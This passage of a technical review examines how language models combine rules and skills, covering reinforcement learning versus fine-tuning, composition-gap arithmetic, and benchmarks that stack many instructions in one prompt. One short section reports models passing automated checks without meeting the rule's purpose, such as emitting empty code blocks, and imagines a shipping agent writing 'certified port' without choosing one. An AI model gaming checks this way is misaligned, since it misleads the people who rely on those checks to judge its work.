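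A difference in starting difficulty might explain it. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with chains of two. Suppose a model solves each part perfectly but passes a result correctly to the next part only 10% of the time. It then solves 10% of chains of two, and has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, the number Kong and colleagues used. A chain of five requires four such transfers, so the model solves only 0.01% of them. Its chance of any success in 16 attempts is about 0.16%, which leaves reinforcement learning almost nothing to reward. If this is right, a company should check whether its agent ever gets joint cases right before relying on reinforcement learning. If it doesn't, the company should start with worked examples of small joint cases.

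### Does training create the ability to combine?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use abilities it already had. They usually test this by letting the model answer each problem k times and counting the problems it gets right at least once, a measure called pass@k. If the original model eventually finds the same answers as the trained one, training may only have changed how often the model gives them.

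Fu and Liu provide evidence that little is new. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same held-out combinations. They used SCAN's longer commands and CFQ, where a model translates questions such as "Who directed Elysium?" into database queries. One version of reinforcement learning rewarded only fully correct answers, while the other gave partial credit for using the right elements and structure.

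| Training | CFQ, one try | CFQ, ten tries | SCAN, one try | SCAN, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.9% | 83.3% | 11.0% | 23.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, all or nothing | 81.6% | 83.4% | 18.6% | 23.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, partial credit | 83.4% | 83.6% | 23.9% | 24.4% |

With one try, reinforcement learning was better on both tasks, but with ten tries the differences almost disappeared. Fu and Liu conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improved how the model ranked answers it could already produce. That is still useful for an agent that gets only one try at booking a shipment. But all three models still could not solve about three-quarters of SCAN's longer commands. Excluding those commands, reinforcement learning improved accuracy by at most about six percentage points on these tasks and the two others Fu and Liu tested.

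The partial scores also show why these commands were so hard. After training with partial credit, the Llama model included 98% of the required actions on average and got 92% of the positions in the structure right, but it got only 23% of whole sequences right.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, found the opposite. They trained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything in its training data. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve held-out problems that it had rarely solved before, even with far more tries. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers instead helped at first, but the gains levelled off.

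Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier researchers found no new abilities because they used tasks on which the original model already did well given enough tries. This could explain the results on CFQ, where the fine-tuned model reached 83% with ten tries, but hardly those on SCAN, where it reached only 24%. Two other differences may matter more for SCAN. Fu and Liu's models seem to have answered directly, without written reasoning, and previous experiments with small models showed that written steps can help a lot. Fu and Liu also started reinforcement learning from a model that had already imitated many combined examples, whereas Yuan and colleagues started from one that knew only single functions.

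Pass@k has the weakness that its result depends heavily on k. A model that answers a problem correctly once in a hundred tries has about a 10% chance of solving it within ten tries and about a 63% chance within a hundred. With enough tries, even a very unreliable model looks capable, while with only ten, an ability the model rarely shows may look absent. A better test is to compare models at much larger k, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did, and on problems where lucky guesses are unlikely.

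The two sides may also be describing different stages of one process. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model sometimes does, but once training has made correct combinations of two rules common, the model will occasionally get a chain of three right, which training can then reward. After many rounds, the model may solve problems that it almost never solved at the start. According to research summarised in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models also improved more from the same reinforcement learning if they already checked their work, backtracked and set themselves subgoals. Models without these habits gained much more when they were first trained on text rich in such behaviour.

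### Company policies in the weights

In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to follow a written policy without having it in the prompt. They generated artificial policies and varied how deeply the conditions were nested. Nesting combines rules by making one condition decide which rule applies next. At depth one, a single if-else choice determines each value the agent has to supply, and at depth three, the agent follows three such choices in turn.

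For supervised fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues wrote up to 30,000 complete worked examples in which a short identifier replaced the policy. They also developed a method that, before this fine-tuning, trains the model on material derived from the policy: paraphrases, questions and answers, demonstrations, and small scenarios for practising the hardest conditions. The table shows the share of tasks completed with 30,000 examples, under policies with five types of task.

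| Model | Depth | Policy in prompt | Worked examples only | With added policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7% | 98% | 99% |
| | 2 | 4% | 59% | 90% |
| | 3 | 1% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| | 2 | 62% | 42% | 57% |
| | 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |

Thousands of worked examples were enough for simple policies but much less effective for nested ones. Part of the drop is due to strict scoring, because each task needs five correct values. If errors are independent, Qwen3's fall from 78% to 36% corresponds to a fall from about 95% to 82% per value. The added training helped most with deeper policies and when there were few examples. With 1,000 examples, it raised Qwen2.5's success at depth three from zero to 36%. Leaving out the scenarios reduced the benefit, which again suggests that practice in applying conditions together helps more than learning their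 wording.

These results do not show how much the agents combined rules, because Liu and colleagues drew test requests at random from everything the policy allowed and did not hold out particular combinations of conditions. An agent that had memorised common branches would also score well. The results also come from single training runs. The older Qwen2.5, which could hardly use the policy in its prompt, did better after training than Qwen3 did with or without the prompt. Training on worked examples can apparently make up for weak instruction-following, at least when the policy stays the same.

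Liu and colleagues also tried their method with only 282 worked examples on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents under written policies. Qwen3-32B completed 27.0% of tasks with the policy in its prompt, 23.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 28.7% with the added training. The added training also shortened the input by about a third. These percentages match 31, 27 and 33 successes out of 115 tasks, so the model probably completed two more tasks with the added training than with the policy in its prompt.

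Changing a rule after training was much harder. For Qwen3 and policies of depth three, Liu and colleagues put new rules in the prompt to override part of the trained policy. Agents trained only on worked examples completed none of these tasks. The added training raised this to at most 25%, compared with 53% for the untrained model with everything in its prompt. When the prompt replaced the whole policy, trained agents completed at most 8%. More worked examples also made the agents worse at answering questions about their own policy. With the added training, their score fell from 59 out of 100 with 1,000 examples to 13 with 30,000. Liu and colleagues suspect that the agents were learning fixed solutions to tasks instead of the rules. If a shipping company trains its hub rule into an agent and later adds a line to the prompt exempting urgent cargo, the agent could therefore keep sending urgent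 orders through the hub.

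## Tests that compare a combined task with its parts

A paired test can distinguish an agent that fails to combine two rules from one that could not apply one of them in the first place. The tester checks each part of a task separately, then gives the agent the whole task, and counts a failure on the whole task as a failure of composition only if the agent passed every part. Tong and colleagues did this when they asked for the two halves of a long path separately.

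### Calculating the composition gap

Suppose an agent has to work out the hazard class of a cargo and then choose a port for that class. On 200 orders, it gets the class right 180 times (90%), the port right 170 times when told the class (85%), and the whole task right 120 times (60%). The drop from 90% to 60% is not all due to poor combining, because even an agent that combined perfectly would fail whenever it failed a part. If failures are independent, such an agent would succeed on 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of orders, by the same reasoning as the p^k formula. The composition gap is the shortfall from that figure:

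gap = p₁ × p₂ − c = 76.5% − 60% = 16.5 percentage points,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates on the parts and c is the success rate on the whole task.

If the failures are not independent, the agent could get both parts right on between 75% and 85% of orders, depending on how often the failures coincide, so the gap could be between 15 and 25 points. A tester who records the result for each order can avoid this uncertainty by calculating b, the share of orders with both parts right. The gap is then b − c.

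Researchers also report the gap in other ways, which give different numbers for the same results. Suppose the agent gets both parts right on 153 of the 200 orders, and completes the whole task on 114 of those 153. The other 6 of its 120 successes are on orders where it had failed a part, perhaps because of luck or different wording.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Both parts right, minus whole task right | (153 − 120) / 200 = 16.5% |
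| Both parts right but whole task wrong, among all orders | 39 / 200 = 19.5% |
| Whole task wrong, among orders with both parts right | 39 / 153 = 25.5% |

### Two facts, or two kinds of reasoning

Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022 as the "compositionality gap". *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) recounts that they asked GPT-3 models two-step recall questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and that the models consistently failed on combinations of steps they could do separately. One of Press and colleagues' questions was when the person who gave the "I have a dream" speech died. The 2025 paper reports that newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, still have a gap on tasks such as going from a book to its author's year of birth. Its prompts were pairs of inputs and outputs, so the models had no worked steps to imitate.

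Writing out the steps seems to remove most of the composition gap on factual questions. In *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models reason step by step through Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions by Press and colleagues. On average, the models got 69% of each kind of step right and 52% of the full questions. Almost none of this drop is a composition gap, because the models got both steps right on only 53% of the questions. A tester who assumed that the steps were independent would have expected both to be right on 48% of the questions, and would have concluded that the models did better on the full questions than on their parts. On two-step arithmetic problems, the average gap was below one percentage point.

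The gap was much larger when Alazraki and colleagues combined two kinds of reasoning. Each of their 180 test questions requires a commonsense choice followed by one arithmetic operation. In one example, an agent has a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and has to store all electrical items in a cabinet. The full question is how many items go in (five). The first sub-question is which items go in, and the second names those items, leaving only the number to work out.

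Across 61 models, median accuracy was above 85% on each step and nearly 75% for getting both steps right, but only 42% on the full questions. Alazraki and colleagues report more detail for 16 of the models. The third column below is the product of the two step accuracies, which is the accuracy expected if the two steps were independent.

| | First step | Second step | Predicted | Both right | Full question |
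|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 83.9% | 68.0% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.3% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6% | 97.8% | 93.5% | 93.9% | 66.7% |
| Average of 16 models | 88.1% | 89.9% | 79.6% | 79.8% | 51.1% |
| Non-expert people | 84.4% | 89.4% | 75.5% | 78.9% | 82.8% |

The average model's accuracy fell from about 89% on a single step to 51% on the full question. Having to get two steps right accounts for about 9 points of this drop, and the other 29 are a composition gap. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning had gaps as large as the others. People had no gap and even did slightly better on the full questions, possibly because different people answered the full question and its parts.

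All 61 models have openly available weights. Alazraki and colleagues' preliminary results for OpenAI's models, on only 60 questions, look better. GPT-4.5 got 84% on each step and 68% on the full questions, against a prediction of 71%. o3-mini got 72% on the full questions, against a prediction of 77%, and GPT-4o did better than predicted. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 15 points below its prediction. With 60 questions these percentages could easily be off by six points, but they suggest that not every model has a gap of 30 points. None of these models is recent.

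### What might cause the gap

Alazraki and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell because the full questions were longer. When they added the irrelevant numbers to the common-sense sub-questions, accuracy fell much less than it did on the full questions. They favour the explanation that questions mixing the two kinds of reasoning are rare in training data, so models treat them as pure arithmetic. The full questions scored lower than their parts on a statistical test of how familiar a text is to a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons that mattered for the full questions overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic step and by 3% with those for the common-sense step.

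The neuron result is weaker than it looks, because some of the overlap between the full question and the arithmetic sub-question may come from their shared answer. The method measures how neurons contribute to representing the correct answer. In the cabinet example, the answer to both questions is "5", while the answer to the common-sense question is a list of tools.

A simpler explanation is that the sub-questions make explicit the choices that the model has to notice for itself in the full question, as in "Which items go into the cabinet?" A result with self-ask also fits this explanation. Press and colleagues developed this prompting method, in which a model writes and answers its own follow-up questions. On AgentCoMa, it only reduced the average gap from 29 points to 27. The models could usually answer the sub-questions when people wrote them, but not when they had to write the questions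 themselves. A shipping agent may similarly go wrong because nothing prompts it to check whether "drums of solvent" are hazardous.

### Screening out lucky answers

A model may pass the test of a part by guessing. Suppose it has learned 70% of the facts in a test and guesses between two answers for the rest. It gets 85% right, but more than a sixth of those right answers are guesses. If the combined task is worded differently and the model guesses again, it will miss about 9% of the facts it got right before. On tasks that need two facts, about 17% of the cases that passed both checks will look like failures of composition, even if the model combines facts perfectly.

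Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, screen each case twice to filter out lucky answers. A model must first correctly answer several paraphrases of a question about each fact, then a sub-question in the form that the full task needs. The full questions are about dates, such as which of two events came first, and require between 2 and 11 facts. Adding the paraphrase screen to the sub-questions removed 15–44% of the cases but lowered each model's overall failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Lucky answers therefore explain some of the apparent failures to combine facts, but not most of them.

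Three models with similar factual recall (88–90% stable answers) differed widely when comparing two events. Among the cases that passed both screens, Qwen3-8B got none of 17 wrong, Qwen2.5-7B got 3 of 25 wrong and DeepHermes-3 got 9 of 19 wrong. The samples are small, and a model with a true failure rate of 16% would have a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 17 cases. But the difference between Qwen3 and DeepHermes is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Yu and colleagues suggest that it came from training, since Qwen3 was trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers and DeepHermes was trained to imitate written reasoning. The two also started from different base models, which could matter as much.

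The failure rate depended on the kind of question as well as the number of facts. With four facts, Qwen3 failed 5 of 13 questions that involved stepping forward in time from one event to the next, and 13 of 14 that involved ranking events. Ranking four events can require up to six comparisons, so the number of facts understates how much work some combinations take.

These failure rates come from models that did not reason in writing. When Yu and colleagues turned on written reasoning, 70–75% of the failures disappeared, which agrees with the experiments on small transformers. The rates therefore overstate the problem for an agent that can reason before it acts.

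Strict screening also leaves few cases to test. If a model gets each fact right 88% of the time, independently, it gets all eight facts in a question right only 36% of the time. Only 11 of the longest questions passed both screens for Qwen3. With untrained base models, fewer than five cases passed at any length. The cases that pass may also involve the most familiar events, which would make them an unrepresentative sample.

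*One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026), a benchmark for robots, shows how misleading a conditional score can be by itself. It gives four models text instructions about which objects a robot should inspect. Each instruction combines two or three constraints, such as excluding one object, not acting on another, or choosing an exact number. The conditional score includes a combination only if the model got every matching single-constraint task right.

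| Model | Single constraints right | Combinations right | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 99.4% | 94.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 64.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.8% | 83.6% | 61.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87.8% | 82.8% | 92.9% |

Qwen2.5 has a perfect conditional score but gets over a third of the combinations wrong. The conditional score leaves out these failures because in each case Qwen2.5 had also failed at least one part. For example, it got only 5% right when an instruction excluded one object and prohibited acting on another. A company choosing between these models would want GLM-5, which gets the most combinations right, even though it ranks third on the conditional score.

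GLM-5's scores are also hard to reconcile. If it gets nearly every individual constraint right, almost every combination should count towards the conditional score, which should then be close to 95%. Possibly the benchmark groups instructions in fours and the conditional score requires all four to be right, since 81 out of 99 groups would give 81.8%. The paper does not report how many cases qualified for the score.

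Some combinations require less combining than others. For example, one instruction is to inspect exactly two objects, object 3 and object 4, and to exclude object 2. The first half is enough to give the answer, so success on such instructions is weak evidence of composition, although failure is worrying. The models also had to answer without written reasoning, which probably made the task harder.

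### Combinations that may be in the training data

Text that a model saw in training can distort a paired test in either direction. Many web pages probably state when Martin Luther King Jr. died alongside a mention of his most famous speech, so a model may answer the full question from memory, which makes the gap look smaller. A model that has memorised the parts but seldom seen them together may show a larger gap than it would if it had to work everything out. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call the first problem combination leakage and argue that it gets worse as models train on more text. Researchers have tried three ways to avoid this leakage.

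One kind of test changes a rule that the model knows well. In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a chess variant that keeps the usual board, pieces and notation, but in which capturing a piece also blows up the pieces next to it. The models chose moves in the same positions under both sets of rules. Co and Konuganti scored each move by how much it lowered the player's chances of winning. The average drop was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under the changed rule. More reasoning made the drop smaller, but not as small as in ordinary chess.

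In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti picked 200 positions where habits from ordinary chess conflict with the changed rule. This is sensible, because a position where the best move stays the same tests little, as does a chain of functions that is equivalent to a training chain. But the ratios therefore describe difficult cases rather than typical play.

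The models' written reasoning gives some evidence about where they went wrong. In the most common failure to combine rules, the model worked out that a move was bad under the changed rule and then played it anyway. A shipping agent would make the same mistake if it wrote that the 9-day route has no certified port and then booked that route for hazardous cargo. A test of the single rule would not detect this mistake, because the agent knows the rule and applies it correctly but does not act on the result.

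The comparison with ordinary chess does not rule out other explanations. Good moves may be harder to find in atomic chess, and mistakes may do more damage, so even a player who combined the rules well might do worse. Atomic chess is also an existing game, and Co and Konuganti took their positions from real games, so the models may have seen some of it in training. An invented rule would reduce that risk, and simple questions about explosions would test more directly whether the models had mastered that rule on its own.

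Another way to avoid leakage is to invent the facts. Yu and colleagues wrote questions about the family relations, positions and numbers of fictional entities. No model could answer even the sub-questions from memory, so for Qwen2.5-7B they put the facts in the prompt. It answered all the sub-questions correctly in only 36 of 165 cases. Yu and colleagues report that it got 88.9% of the full questions wrong in those cases, but their figures for the five kinds of question add up to 28 failures out of 36, or 78%, which is still high. Because the facts were in the prompt, forgetting them cannot explain the failures.

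A model can't recall the answer to a question about invented facts, but it may still have been trained on the same kind of puzzle with other names. When the facts are in the prompt, the test measures how well the model combines information it has just read rather than knowledge it learned in training. Such a test is relevant to agents whose rules are in the prompt, but it shows less about rules stored in the weights.

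The third approach uses no held-out combinations. Xu and colleagues show a model every example and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. In their task, a string of four letters determines a grid of 16 cells. Each letter has two possible values, so there are 16 possible strings, and each letter controls its own four cells. A model that has found this structure needs only eight rules, one for each value of each letter, while one that hasn't may just list all 16 examples.

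To score the program, Xu and colleagues count how many letters and cells its rules mention. Eight rules with one letter and four cells each come to 8 × 5 = 40, while listing 16 examples with four letters and 16 cells each comes to 16 × 20 = 320. Each wrong output adds 20, as if the program had to list that example separately. With L as the total, limited to the range from 40 to 320, the score is

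100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40).

A program with the right eight rules scores 100, and a list of examples scores 0. A program with eight short rules that gets two of the 16 grids wrong has L = 80 and scores 86.

When the first letter controlled the first row, the second letter the second row and so on, o3-mini scored 96 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90. When each letter controlled four random cells, no model scored above 10, although eight rules were still enough. Shuffling which letter controlled which row lowered DeepSeek-R1's score to 27, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 85 to 79. The models were given every example, so most seem to have relied on a familiar layout to find the parts.

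Xu and colleagues claim only that their method reduces leakage "to some extent", since a model may have seen similar programs in training. The score also depends on hand-made procedures for extracting the rules from a program, which may not work on more complicated tasks. Poor programming skills probably don't explain the low scores on random cells, because four models wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time when given the rules in words.

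A more basic problem is that writing a rule and using it may be different abilities. Xu and colleagues also showed models half of the examples and asked them to fill in grids for new strings, as in an ordinary test of held-out combinations. In the simplest layout, Qwen-Max got all of the new grids right but scored only 47 for its programs. Across models, the two measures were not significantly correlated. An agent may therefore write out its company's policy correctly but apply it badly, or the reverse.

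## Tests that add more and more rules to a prompt

Researchers can easily vary the number of rules in a prompt, and a program can check each rule if the rules are simple. They have used such tests to measure how fast success falls as rules are added. Strict success, the share of tasks in which the model satisfies every rule, often falls to almost zero. This does not show that models are bad at combining rules. If a model follows each rule with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it satisfies all k rules with probability p^k, which approaches zero as k grows even if mistakes are rare.

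There are three competing explanations for why a model is less likely to follow every rule as more are added. One is accumulation: the model breaks each rule as often as it would if given that rule alone, but more rules give it more chances to fail. Another is load, where every added rule makes the model somewhat worse at following all the others. The third is interference between particular rules, such as a length limit that leaves no room for a required list. A company could respond to accumulation by making the agent follow individual rules more reliably, to load by giving it fewer rules at a time, and to interference by finding and rewriting the rules that clash.

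### Separating accumulation from load

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, introduced ManyIFEval, which consists of 216 writing tasks and 15 rules that a program can check. Each task appears with one to ten compatible rules, so that only the number of rules changes. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reports from their data that GPT-4o satisfied 94% of rules given alone and 85% of rules given ten at a time. These two figures allow a simple comparison:

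| | Strict success with ten rules |
|---|---|
| If each rule succeeded as often as alone (0.94^10) | 54% |
| If each rule succeeded 85% of the time (0.85^10) | 20% |
| Measured | 21% |

Accumulation therefore explains the drop from 94% to 54%, and the lower success per rule explains almost all of the remaining drop. Load appears to cause that lower success, but Kutomanov objects that even compatible rules restrict the same text, so each new rule can make the others harder to satisfy. Some of the decline may therefore be due to harder tasks instead of a weaker model.

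Harada and colleagues' second test, on Python code, supports this objection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines within 79 characters 97% and 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% and 20% of the time when there were five others. One of those five requires a licence notice, which may have introduced long lines. If so, the drop comes from interference between two particular rules, which an average over all rules would hide.

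On average, though, the number of rules predicted strict success well. A logistic regression using only this number had an error of about 10%, even for combinations that Harada and colleagues had left out when fitting it. Pass rates also depended heavily on the method of checking. With ten rules, GPT-4o acting as a judge passed 66% of the responses, while the program passed only 21%.

### One to twelve rules at once

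*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tests 15 models on a wider range of rules. Its Constraint Saturation Evaluation has 36 types of rule, such as an exact number of sentences, a forbidden letter, a table of a given size or the solution to a logic puzzle. Each task gives the model a topic and between one and twelve randomly chosen rules. A program discards contradictory combinations and checks the response against every rule.

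With one rule, the models succeeded 70.7% of the time on average. Vasileva fitted these curves for k rules:

success per rule = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

strict success = e^(−0.376k) + 0.003

The first curve, fitted to tasks with up to eight rules, predicted the results for nine to twelve rules to within 0.2 percentage points on average. In the second curve, each added rule multiplies strict success by about 0.69, apart from the small constant. The table gives values from both curves and the strict success expected if rules failed independently at the same average success per rule.

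| Rules | Success per rule | Strict success | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 56% | 22% | 10% |
| 8 | 41% | 5% | 0.08% |
| 12 | 29% | 1.4% | below 0.001% |

For each model, Vasileva also reports the smallest number of rules at which strict success falls below half. That number was seven for GPT-5.5, six for Claude 4.7 Opus, four for Gemini 3.1 Pro and three or fewer for the other twelve models, including Kimi K2.6, which was below half with one rule.

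Vasileva's results show a strong effect of load as well as accumulation, although she describes the decline purely as accumulation. GPT-5.5 satisfied 98.4% of rules given alone. At that rate, with independent failures, it would have completed 89% of seven-rule tasks. Instead, its success per rule fell to 83.8%, and it completed fewer than half. Harder rules are unlikely to explain this, because the average difficulty of the rules did not differ significantly between small and large tasks.

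Some of the apparent effect of adding rules came from the limit on response length. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth to second place when its limit rose from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three rules to five with a higher limit. A model that reasons at length may run out of tokens before it finishes its answer, and so fail rules it could have followed.

### Which rules fail first

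As more rules were added, the models' success with structural rules, such as exact counts of words or paragraphs, fell twice as fast as with rules about which words or letters to use, relative to their success with each rule on its own. One of the steepest drops was for a rule that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. The models followed it 86% of the time when it was the only rule, but less than half as often once there were four rules. Their success with a ban on a single word fell much less, from 98% when it was the only rule to about 87% with eight or more rules.

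Vasileva's explanation is that some rules require constant attention while the model writes, whereas others need only one decision. To measure this, she subtracts the rate of full success from a score that gives partial credit. A response with 48 words instead of 50 gets a partial score of about 0.96 but fails the rule. Rules with a larger difference tended to decline faster (correlation of −0.58 with the slope).

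The rule forbidding a letter doesn't fit this explanation well. A model has to avoid the letter in every word, and the difference between the two scores was large, yet the rule's success rate in tasks with eight or more rules was still 95% of its initial rate. When models broke the rule, the first violation usually came in the first fifth of the response, so they seem either to use the letter early or to avoid it throughout.

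A model can also pass a check without doing what the rule was for. In 82% of the responses that passed the check for a rule requiring code blocks, the blocks were empty. Similarly, a shipping agent might pass a test that only looks for the words "certified port" by writing them in an order's notes without choosing a certified port.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva used the coefficient φ to measure how strongly failures of two rules coincide in the same response. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The average over 601 pairs of rules was only 0.067. The highest values were for rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, one extra sentence breaks both a rule about the number of sentences and a rule that their first letters must spell a word. She concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the strict success rate is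 roughly the product of the individual rules' success rates.

The pooled results do not fit this conclusion. With eight rules, average success per rule was 40.7%, and 0.407^8 is about 0.075%. Measured strict success was 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging over models that follow rules at very different rates. Suppose one agent satisfies each rule 90% of the time and another only 10%. Their average is 50%, which would give a strict success rate of 0.4% on tasks with eight rules (0.5^8). But the first agent would complete 43% of those tasks and the second almost none, for an average of about 22%. Doing the same calculation separately for each of the 15 models gives an average of 1.5%, of which GPT-5.5 contributes about three-quarters.

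Differences in difficulty between rules do not have this effect if tasks draw rules at random. Suppose a model follows half the rules 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its success rate on a two-rule task is then 81% if both rules are easy, 9% if one is easy and one is hard, and 1% if both are hard. Half of all tasks are mixed and a quarter are of each other kind, so the average is 25%, the square of the 50% average for single rules. Strict success is higher than this only if easy rules tend to occur together. The program that removes contradictions might cause some of this clustering, because it rejects about 82% of random combinations of eight rules.

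The remaining discrepancy suggests that failures cluster more than the small φ implies. Eight rules form 28 pairs, so even weak correlations add up. Suppose each model's success rate varies from response to response (following a beta distribution) just enough to give every pair of rules a φ of 0.067. Expected strict success, averaged over the 15 models, is then about 2.7% instead of 1.5%. Vasileva also used the median φ across models, which a few models with strongly clustered failures would barely affect. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro were probably such models, because they refused about half of the possible tasks that they failed, and a refusal breaks many rules at once.

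Failures also cluster within single models, where averaging across models cannot be the cause. GPT-5.5 satisfied 85.8% of the rules when given six, so its strict success would be 40% if failures were independent, but it completed at least half of the tasks. Independence predicts 33% for Claude 4.7 Opus with five rules, and it also completed at least half. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, independence does predict the right threshold. Assuming independence is therefore a fair approximation for some models, but a developer who needs to know strict success should measure it directly.

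### Is there a phase transition?

Vasileva calls the collapse a phase transition, which usually means an abrupt change at a critical point, as when water freezes. Large random logic puzzles also have such a point, a ratio of constraints to variables below which nearly all of them have a solution and above which nearly none do. The pooled curve for strict success has no such point, because each added rule removes about the same share of the remaining successes. Vasileva uses the term for the widening gap between success per rule and strict success, which any repeated multiplication would produce.

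The thresholds also depend on the success rate required. GPT-5.5 stays above 50% strict success until the seventh rule, but a company that required 90% could probably give it only two or three of these rules. Only two of the 15 models reached the limit of five or six rules that Vasileva likens to estimates of human working memory, and that limit would change if the required success rate did.

Some models may still decline more abruptly than the average, since averaging smooths out their curves. In IFScale, a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) that Kutomanov reviews, 20 models had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of required words, then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a steady rate, while GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.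 With 500 required words, even the best model included only 68% of them.

### Planning, checking and trying again

Vasileva tried three ways of improving strict success, each on three models. Asking a model to plan before writing did not help. As rules were added, the average success per rule fell at almost the same rate with or without a plan, and planning lowered GPT-5.5's threshold from eight rules to seven. Asking models to check and correct their answers raised strict success by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

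Giving a model five attempts helped more. At the number of rules where retries helped most, Vasileva's three models gained 22 to 24 points, but would have gained 51 to 54 if the attempts had been independent. Although the five answers were nearly always different, they tended to fail on the same tasks.

Correction and retries each raised the threshold by only one or two rules. Retries help only if something can identify the correct answer among the five. A shipping company could use a program to check whether a route includes a certified port, but checking whether an order is "urgent" may be as hard as the original task.

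### Rules that get in each other's way

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) argue that interference is the main cause of the decline. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini up to 20 rules at once, drawn from a set of 22. The models followed about 96% of rules given alone. With 20 rules, Sonnet followed 60%, Gemini 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. These are success rates per rule, so accumulation alone cannot explain the decline.

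Some of the failures were unavoidable, because Anand and Chattaraj did not remove contradictory combinations. Of the 231 possible pairs of rules, 15 contradict each other, and a random set of 20 rules contains about 12 of these pairs. Nine of the 15 involve JSON, a strict data format that leaves no room for headings or a separate summary line. A response in JSON can satisfy at most 12 of the 22 rules, while one that ignores the JSON rule could satisfy up to 18 if these pairs are the only conflicts. Following the JSON rule can therefore break many others, but GPT-5-mini's 20% is too low for contradictions to be the only cause.

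To find other conflicts, Anand and Chattaraj gave the models every pair of rules and compared the success rate for each pair with the product of the rates for its two rules alone. Sonnet's success rate was significantly below the product for 26 of the 216 possible pairs (12%, which is outside their stated 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6%). For example, Sonnet always wrote exactly five bullet points when given only that rule, and always included a section listing its assumptions when given only that one, but it never did both when given the two rules together. Both rules can be satisfied, for instance by numbering the assumptions instead of using bullets. Sonnet had to find such a format, much as the shipping agent has to find the 18-day route.

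These conflicts don't fully explain the decline either. Sonnet also had 42 pairs that did better than the product, and GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicts but declined the most. Anand and Chattaraj attribute GPT-5-mini's decline to accumulation, but "load" would be a better word because the model's success per rule fell so far.

Vasileva's low correlations are compatible with the evidence for interference, because the two studies measured different things. φ measures whether two rules fail in the same responses, not whether adding one makes the other fail more often. Suppose a model always satisfies each of two rules alone, but satisfies each only half the time when they appear together, with independent failures. Then φ is zero, although each rule makes the other harder to satisfy. Anand and Chattaraj's measure would detect this, because it compares the joint success rate, 25%, with the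 product of the separate rates, 100%. Vasileva's results therefore do not support her conclusion that choosing which rules to combine cannot help.

Anand and Chattaraj also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list of rules before the models used it. Sonnet grouped and merged related rules and stated which rule takes priority in a conflict. Averaged over lists of 8 to 20 rules, the rewrite raised GPT-5-mini's success per rule by 11 percentage points and Gemini's by 3.3, but had no clear effect on Sonnet's. Merely reordering or lengthening the list helped GPT-5-mini much less. Stating priorities may have helped because these lists, unlike Vasileva's tasks, contained contradictions. Even with the rewrite, GPT-5-mini followed only 32% of the rules in lists of 20.

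When a prompt doesn't say which of two conflicting rules takes priority, models seem to favour some kinds of rule over others. In a separate set of deliberately contradictory tasks, Vasileva asked models to avoid a letter and also to include words that contain it. They usually included the words. When one rule banned digits and another required them, they usually left digits out. These patterns were similar across all 15 models, and the one for the letter and the required words stayed the same when other rules were added. A company that doesn't rank its rules may therefore get consistent behaviour it didn't choose.

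### Load without shared requirements

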